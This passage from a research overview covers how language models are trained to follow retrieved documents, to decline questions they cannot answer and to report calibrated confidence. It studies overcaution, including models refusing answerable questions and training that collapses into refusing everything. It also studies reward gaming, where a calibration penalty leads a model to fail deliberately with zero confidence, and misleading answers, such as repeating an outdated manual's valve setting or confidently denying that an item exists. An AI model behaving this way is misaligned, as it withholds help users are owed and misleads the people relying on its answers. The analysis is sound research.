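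In the results below, "Answered correctly" covers questions whose evidence was in the retrieved passages, and "Noticed the gap" covers the others.

| Model and dataset | Answered correctly, before | After | Noticed the gap, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 79% | 74% | 42% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 90% | 92% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 71% | 70% | 31% | 75% |
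| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27% | 89% | 89% | 45% |

The clearest gain is on QASPER, where both models became much better at detecting missing evidence, with little or no loss of right answers. On HotpotQA, Llama went from refusing almost everything to answering too readily. Its average over the two columns still rose from 58% to 67%, but a hospital might reasonably have preferred the original model, which was less likely to answer without evidence.

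Comparisons on the same Qwen model show how much the choice of reward matters. ARENA, which does not reward the model for detecting missing evidence, answered 91% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly but detected only 39% of the gaps in the evidence. TrustAlign, which trains on preference pairs, detected 97% of the gaps but answered only 11% of the answerable questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences in their results may be noise, and they tested no large models.

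### Commercial versions and the FACTS Grounding test

Contextual AI, a company that builds RAG products for businesses, sells what it calls a grounded language model, which it trained to favor supplied documents over remembered facts. Anthropic offers developers a citations feature that splits their documents into sentences and links Claude's claims to the ones it used. The software copies the quoted text directly from the document, so the quotation is genuine, but Claude can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

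Google's FACTS Grounding test measures how well a model sticks to a document. It gives the model a text of up to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), often from finance, law or medicine, and asks for a long answer or summary based only on that text. Two other models judge the result. A response fails if it contains a single informative claim that the prompt doesn't support, or if it is too vague to be useful. Without the second rule, a model could pass by writing only that a company "faced challenges".

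*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 15 models. The table shows some of these scores next to the same models' scores on questions answered from memory.

| Model | Grounding | From memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 43% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% |

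A buyer can't infer how well a model keeps to a supplied document from how well it recalls facts, or the reverse. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at recall but somewhat worse at keeping to a document. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the weaker models at recall, yet it easily beat o3 at keeping to a document.

In March 2026, GPT-5.2, which is now several releases old, led the grounding test with 76%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) records a score of 83.6% for an earlier leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two scores aren't comparable because Google kept the same prompts but replaced the judges in between, so the lower score doesn't show that models got worse.

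The judges themselves make many mistakes. Google compared them with people on 320 responses, of which people considered 252 grounded and 68 not. The published error rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

If the judges were this strict with every model, a model whose responses were all supported by the document would score only about 78%, and GPT-5.2 would be close to that maximum. The strictness probably varies, because the same arithmetic gives 42% to a model whose responses are all ungrounded, and o3 scored less than that, though vague answers may also have cost it points. Either way, a score of 70% does not mean that 30% of the answers contained an unsupported claim.

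### An out-of-date manual

Suppose a company's 2021 service manual for a pump says to set the relief valve to 8 bar. In 2024 the company published a safety notice lowering the setting to 6 bar, but nobody updated the manual in the repair assistant's document collection. The model learned about the notice in training. A technician asks the assistant for the correct setting.

The table compares four possible answers. The last column shows the share of GRACE's answer credit each would get if the reference answer were "8 bar".

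| Answer | Faithful to the manual? | Honest, if the model believes 6 bar? | Answer credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "8 bar." | Yes | No | 100% |
| "6 bar." | No | Yes, though it hides its source | 50% |
| "The 2021 manual says 8 bar." | Yes | True but misleading | 50% |
| "The 2021 manual says 8 bar, but I recall a later notice lowering it to 6. Please check." | Yes, with an outside claim added | Yes | 20% |

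Document-following training rewards the first answer most. That answer is faithful to the document but false, so the technician will set the valve too high. If the model believes the setting should be 6 bar, the answer is also dishonest.

A defender of this training could reply that the model may have changed its mind. Documents are usually more reliable than memory, so a sensible model that reads "8 bar" in the official manual should often conclude that its memory is wrong. Its answer of "8 bar" would then be a sincere mistake. This reply is weaker if the model remembers the notice, which explains why the manual is wrong. Researchers could investigate by leaving the manual in the prompt and asking the model whether the manual's figure is still correct. If the model says no, it probably did not believe its first answer.

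A better reply is that the model can attribute the claim to its source. "The 2021 manual specifies 8 bar" is faithful to the document and true, even if 8 bar is the wrong setting. A lawyer's assistant can likewise report what an overruled case held, as long as it presents the holding as that court's view and not as current law. Attribution also shows the technician where to check the figure, and the manual's date suggests that the figure may be old.

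That doesn't settle the matter, though, because the technician wants to know how to set the valve and will take the manual's figure as advice. If the model has information about the notice and leaves it out, it misleads the technician with a true statement, which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models forbid. Only the fourth answer is fully honest. Its request that the technician check also protects the company if the model has the details of the notice wrong.

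The training and tests described here do little to encourage that answer. The preferred answers in *Context-DPO* state the altered facts without a qualifier such as "according to the passage". Its main score does not count a response as faithful if it also gives the real answer, so the fourth reply would fail. FACTS Grounding tells models to use only the supplied text, and a judge applying its rules would fail the fourth reply for mentioning a notice that isn't in that text.

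GRACE does better, because its evidence block shows the user which sentence the answer came from. But the answer's score drops with every word that isn't in the reference, so "The 2021 manual says 8 bar" scores no higher than the unfaithful "6 bar". GRACE also never gives the model a false document, so it doesn't teach the model to say that the evidence looks wrong.

Changing these incentives would not be technically difficult. A test could include documents with known errors that the model can recognise, and give full credit only to answers that report the document's claim and flag the doubt. A company could also tell its assistant to name the document and its date, and to mention any conflict. Some buyers would have good reason not to want this, since an assistant that keeps questioning correct manuals would soon annoy its users.

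Commercial products preserve attribution to varying degrees. Anthropic's citations feature keeps a link to the exact source sentence, and the legal research tools tested in *Hallucination-Free?* listed the documents they had retrieved. But the researchers found many cases where Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, lawyers saw the rule without the link and warning flag that would have shown it was outdated.

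## Training models to say they do not know

When neither the supplied documents nor the model's memory contains the answer, the model should say so. Developers can train for this, but some models still guess after the training, and others learn to decline questions they could have answered.

### Learning from labelled examples

Early methods used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. The usual examples gave a correct answer to every question, including ones the model couldn't have answered, so it learned to always give an answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) based the examples on which questions the model could answer. They asked it each training question once. If it was right, they added "I am sure" to the example, and if it was wrong, they kept the correct answer but added "I am unsure". In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaced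 the answer. The trained models also separated right answers from wrong ones better on a dataset they had not trained on, so the team called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks.

Models trained this way often refuse too much. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives one reason: a model can represent two questions almost identically even though their training labels are opposite. Suppose a model can correctly give one footballer's birthday but not another's. Training on both examples may teach it to decline both questions.

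In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of a model learning to decline questions it could previously answer. They trained the model on factual questions with a version of R-Tuning that used "I don't know" as the answer whenever all 256 attempts at a question had failed. Before this training, the model got 83% right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Afterwards, it declined 91% of the problems and got 2% right.

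### One update with eight answers

Wei and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training favours answers with a positive advantage.

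Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, the average reward is (1 − 5 + 0)/8 = −0.5. Training reinforces "I don't know" because its reward of 0 is above average. The last two columns show what happens if "I don't know" also earns −1.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage |
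| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1 | +1 | +2.12 | +1 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.38 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.71 | −1 | −0.38 |

Right-or-wrong scoring discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. With the three-way reward, the effect on abstention depends on the balance of right and wrong answers. If five answers are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is +0.5 and an abstention's advantage is −0.71. Training favours abstention only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold implied by a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

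The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that came with retrieved documents. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training | Answered | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3% | 48.8% | 43.5% | 53% |
| Copying correct answers | 100% | 50.7% | 49.3% | 51% |
| R-Tuning | 81.5% | 48.4% | 33.1% | 59% |
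| Right-or-wrong reward | 99.8% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 76.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 74% |

Right-or-wrong training produced the most right answers. Per 100 questions, it gave 4 more right answers than TruthRL, but also 20 more wrong ones. Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model half a point for each abstention. It then declined a third of the questions and got only 50.5% of all questions right, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 74% to 76%.

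### How reasoning training removes abstention

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, mostly on maths and coding problems with answers that a program can check. Almost all of these problems have a solution, so models are rarely rewarded for saying that a problem has none. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this training affected four small models' responses to unsolvable problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter contest problems to make them unsolvable. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must work out which from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so it has no unique answer. A model with ordinary reasoning training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

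After that training, none of the four models declined more than 2% of the altered problems. Making 10% of the training problems unsolvable largely fixed this in three of them. One version of Qwen2.5 7B then declined 90% of the altered problems, up from 2%, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a harder contest.

The same model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that the skill carries over from maths to facts. But every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well.

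Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar loss across 20 datasets. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Two models with reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. The reasoning models, which are now old, often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. In such cases the model already has the information it needs, so training only has to make the model use it.

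### When a model stops answering altogether

Penalties can push a model too far the other way. Suppose a model would get half of its training questions right 95% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering an easy question earns 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.10 − 3 × 0.90 = −2.60. The possible policies score as follows:

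| Policy | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Answer everything | −0.90 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.40 |

Training can move the model from the first policy to the second and leave it there. The average reward rises as it does, so the developer sees steady improvement. Once all eight sampled answers to a question are "I don't know", they all earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question provides no training signal.

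Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out why the usual safeguard doesn't prevent this. Let *a* be the model's probability of answering. The reward's push on the decision to answer is proportional to:

*a*(1 − *a*) × (average score from answering)

At *a* = 50% the first factor is 0.25, but at *a* = 0.8% it is only 0.008. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should counter the drift. But the penalty's effect contains the same factor, so both effects weaken together. The model also does worse on easy questions because the same parameters control whether it answers easy and hard ones.

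The researchers tracked 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, though it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 100%, so those questions had caused the drop. A larger model's probability of answering also dropped, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

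Che and colleagues fix this by removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it receives separate rewards for answering correctly and for reporting its confidence accurately. The finished product withholds an answer when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. With this method, the share of questions the small model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

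The researchers built their training mix to cause a collapse and made the model choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They did not test ordinary refusals in free text. TruthRL did not collapse, perhaps because answering every question in its training data didn't lose points on average. This explanation fits the CRAG results, where Llama already gave more right answers than wrong ones before training.

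Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw the same collapse and repaired it while keeping abstention in training. They replaced the average reward with:

(1 − *c*) log *S* + *c* log(1 − *E*)

Here *S* is the chance of success, *E* is the chance of error, and *c* sets how cautious the model should be. As *S* approaches zero, log *S* falls without limit, so training strongly pushes a model that always abstains to start answering again. On AIME, a difficult maths contest, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

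That is a very good tradeoff, but the remaining answers are not especially reliable. If 79.1% were wrong at first, at most 20.9% were right, so at most 17.8% were right afterwards. At best, two-thirds of the answers the model still gave were right, even though *c* was 0.8. This is partly because of the formula. For a problem that the model would get right 10% of the time, the formula is highest when the model attempts it about 22% of the time, whereas a strict 80% threshold would rule out attempting it at all.

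### Letting the user set the required accuracy

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains the model to use one confidence threshold, but a law firm and a games company need different ones. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the question, and found that existing models answered too often when given a threshold this way. Earlier attempts to train a single model to follow many thresholds had failed.

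*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the division by the standard deviation. Take a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, with an error penalty of *L*. The average reward is −*L*/8 and the standard deviation is √7 × *L*/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or −2.65, whatever *L* is. A penalty of 9 therefore teaches the model no more caution than a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues likewise concluded that when answers are rare, this division turns every intended threshold into 50%.

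He and colleagues therefore subtracted the average but skipped the division. This let the large penalties at high targets dominate training, so the team gradually scaled down all the rewards at those targets. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor doesn't change when answering is the better choice.

The method was tested on eight benchmarks. As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the prompt was therefore enough to make a single model more cautious and more accurate, but 81% is still short of the 90% requested.

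The control was much weaker for facts than for maths. A 30-billion-parameter model met its targets on AIME, but on a version of SimpleQA it missed them by 37 percentage points on average. It got only 8% of those questions right when it had to answer them all, and it still answered too many when it could decline. Invented citations are also errors of recall, so a law firm can't yet rely on this method to deliver the accuracy it asks for.

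### What an unanswered question costs

A customer pays for answers, so every abstention removes some of the product's value. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied this trade-off in models that search Wikipedia to answer questions. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward for abstaining depended on how hard the model found the question:

reward for abstaining = 1 − *p*^γ

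Here *p* is how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and γ, the "courage" factor, controls how readily the model abstains. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.13 on a question the earlier version got right half the time and 0.45 on one it got right 5% of the time. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model that was first trained on a larger model's worked examples. Each wrong answer lowers the score by 1 or 3 points.

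| γ | Answered | Right, as a share of answers | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 56% | 55 | 44 | 12 | −76 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 66% | 53 | 28 | 25 | −31 |
| 1 | 62% | 74% | 46 | 16 | 30 | −2 |

Raising γ from 0 to 0.2 makes the model abstain more, which loses about 2 right answers and removes 16 wrong ones. Raising it further to 1 loses 7 more right answers and removes only 12 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.6 times the value of a right answer. At a penalty of 3 times that value, the business would do better without the product at any of these settings.

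These scores count an abstention as zero, as if staff could take over at no extra cost. If each handover loses a tenth of the value of a right answer, the second step is worthwhile only when an error loses more than about 0.75 times that value. A support desk that bought the assistant to reduce its staff might put the cost of a handover much higher.

Adjusting the abstention reward to the question's difficulty helped only slightly when the model had already had its initial training. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the model answered 76% of questions and got 65% of those right. With an adaptive reward (γ = 0.25), it answered 78% and got 66% of those right. The difference was much greater without the initial training, when a fixed reward of only 0.05 made the model refuse 99.9% of questions. The researchers also warn that their method could make a model refuse more questions about minority cultures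 or in less common languages, because models tend to know less about them. Customers who ask such questions would then get fewer answers for the same price.

### Saying what is missing

An abstention is more useful if it tells the user what to do next. The best reply to the prednisone question is to ask for the dog's weight. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reply this way. On an unanswerable question, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On an answerable question, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

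| Measure | Before training | Abstain-R1 | Trained without unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 9.4% | 68.1% | 4.4% |
| Declined with the right explanation | 0.6% | 55.1% | 3.1% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 48.8% | 57.2% | 67.5% |
| Answerable questions wrongly declined | 18.8% | 20.4% | 0.5% |

Compared with the original model, Abstain-R1 seems to improve abstention with almost no loss of accuracy. The model in the last column is a fairer comparison because it had the same training except for the part on abstaining. Compared with that model, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and Abstain-R1 declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved much of the gain without training, raising the rate of correct explanations to 44.4% for the original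 model and 60.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

The rewards also limit what the model learns. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. The training therefore teaches the model to detect when a question lacks information, but favors guessing when the model itself lacks the knowledge. Liang and colleagues would need a different reward to discourage invented birthdays or court cases.

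### From trivia to documents, search and long tasks

Some of this training carries over to new tasks. After training on CRAG, the TruthRL model's error rate on HotpotQA questions with documents fell from 49.0% to 14.9%. The TruthRL model declined only 2.7% of GSM8K problems and got 84.6% right, while the R-Tuning model had refused almost all of them. But all these questions have short answers that are easy to mark.

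Transfer is less certain when the reason for abstaining changes. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect unanswerable questions. In all six models tested, a probe trained on one set of maths problems also worked on another, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 where chance gives 0.5. Transfer between maths problems and questions about documents depended on the model and which part of it the probe read. In four of the six models, the overall results fell short of a standard the team had set in advance. A model may therefore need separate training to notice when a number is missing in a maths problem and when a passage is missing from a document.

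Searching once can help a model recognise that it lacks an answer, but further searches can make it less likely to say so. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and a copy of its wiki from March 2025. The answers to 300 of the questions were only in pages written later. In 38 of 40 set-ups, a single search made the models admit more often that they lacked the answer. Allowing up to two more searches made them admit this less often in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The additional passages on related subjects may make it seem that the answer must be among them.

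Some models denied that the thing they were asked about existed. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, which the later pages list as 4 points, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and "would provide 0 armor points". The model could not have known this, because the game could have added the item after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without search, turning on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 models admit ignorance significantly less often, and denials like this one replaced most of the lost admissions. Thakur and colleagues point out that a player who has just seen the item would spot the mistake, but another AI system using the answer might not.

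In longer tasks, a model has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which a player reveals squares on a grid and loses by hitting a hidden mine. When the model was rewarded only for winning, it won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, with errors rising towards the end as its chances of winning shrank. When it also received half a point for avoiding the mines without finishing, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Safer moves may have improved its results by keeping more games winnable.

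These games lasted only twelve turns and had an obvious safe option. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or other long tasks, where the equivalent of "I don't know" might be undoing changes to a database or handing the job to a person. They note that the right fallback is hard to specify and varies between fields, so a company would have to define it for each kind of work before training a model to use it.

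## Training models to state how sure they are

A model can attach a confidence number to each answer instead of abstaining, so that the customer can discard answers below a chosen threshold. This only works if the numbers are accurate, but many models rate almost every answer as nearly certain.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five with 60% confidence, of which two are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

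ECE = 5/10 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The stated confidence is therefore off by 15 percentage points on average. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on forecasting in *Monthly Weather Review*, looks at each answer separately. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference from the stated confidence:

Brier score = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

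Lower is better for both measures. Six of the ten answers were right, so a model that attached 60% to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but nobody could tell from its numbers which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random numbers score 0.5, and perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones scores 1.

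| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Corrected to 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The Brier score penalizes both faults, and here it ranks the constant 60% last. Correcting the stated confidence levels fixes the calibration but doesn't change AUROC, because answers that had the same confidence level before the correction still share one after it.

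### Why the penalty is squared

Let *p* be the true chance that an answer is right and *q* the stated confidence. The squared penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so on average it is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*. The model therefore gets the smallest average penalty by stating the true chance.

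Without the square, the average penalty would be *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which keeps falling as *q* rises whenever *p* is above 50%. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then do best by claiming 100%.

### What later training does to calibration

Pretrained models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the probability a model gives to "A", "B", "C" or "D" serves as its confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training made these probabilities match GPT-4's accuracy much less closely.

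Anthropic researchers had seen the same pattern a year earlier. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that calibration improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, but depended on the format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. A model trained with reinforcement learning looked badly overconfident, but a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. This setting divides the model's log-odds by 2.5, which turns 98% on a two-option question into about 83%. The training had therefore probably exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information about which answers were doubtful.

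Overconfidence also varied between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple, extended the finding to open questions and offered an explanation. The researchers asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were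 not reliably well calibrated with any of these ways of answering.

Pretraining tends to correct probabilities that are too high or too low, because doing so improves the model's predictions. This works for the meaning of a whole answer only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. With step-by-step reasoning it often can't, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument and supported the rest with experiments.

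### Three places to find a confidence number

All of these results concern probabilities and repeated answers, not what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. These ways of measuring a model's confidence have different weaknesses.

Word probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain if the developer exposes them. They suit multiple-choice questions, but in free-form responses the same answer can have different probabilities depending on its wording, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Reasoning also inflates them, because a model that has reached an answer in its reasoning will write it down with high probability.

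Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree avoids the wording problem. If seven of ten answers give the same date, the confidence is 70%. However, ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes only one response and works with any model, including one whose probabilities are hidden. But the number is often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Later training damaged the first two sources of confidence, but stated numbers were often poor even before anyone trained models specifically to give them.

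### Adding a confidence term to the reward

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) trains the stated number directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared penalty:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

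If the model states its true chance *p* of being right, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the evidence. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets.

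| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, using word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
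| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The scores in the second row are what a model would get if it said "100%" every time. Its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its AUROC is no better than chance. The same model's word probabilities were badly inflated, but on familiar questions they separated right from wrong answers better than anything else in the table, so they contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not.

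Fixing this with RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from making the model reflect. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers in different attempts at the same question, with high confidence in each, so its confidence in them added up to more than 100%.

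One reason for the remaining error is that models rarely state low confidence before this training starts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5% of responses sampled from three small recent models stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model tries, and the less likely the model is to state a number, the more weakly training pushes it towards that number. During one RLCR run, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned roughly what confidence to state overall, but much less about when to change it. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

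Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to copy examples that cover the whole range of confidence. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that response, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, a right response gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. Across all its responses to that question, the targets still average 40%. Adding this stage before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on maths and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects.

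### How a calibration reward can teach a model to fail

The weight on the confidence penalty determines whether a model can score better by failing on purpose. If the weight is *k*, a model that states its true chance *p* of being right scores *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average, while a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. RLCR sets *k* at 1, so a model does better by trying whenever it has any chance of being right. With *k* at 2, the average becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the model does better by failing on purpose. If the reward contains only the Brier penalty, a model can get a perfect score on every question by failing deliberately.

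Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, checked whether this happens in practice by comparing reward functions on three small models and four datasets. They used only one model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with all four datasets. The table shows that model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some of the sources removed, and on the easier problems in DeepMath, a maths dataset.

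| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| The same with the Brier weight doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled weight, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath it gave up even on easy problems, perhaps for the same reason that hard questions worsened results on easy ones when models learned to abstain. In some runs the model ended up replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated.

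The doubled weight did almost no harm on the other two datasets, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem. Training on correctness alone left the models overconfident, and the RLCR weighting avoided both problems.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which a hospital might prefer. In theory, none of them gives the model an incentive to fail. But the one most skewed against overconfidence cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%, so a proof about incentives doesn't guarantee the result of training.

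### Combining confidence with abstention

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applies a confidence penalty to models that answer from retrieved documents and may abstain. It measures confidence by the average probability of the words in the model's answer, rather than by asking the model for a number. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, in each case minus half the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer scores −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%. It never scores above −1, so the model can't gain by failing on purpose.

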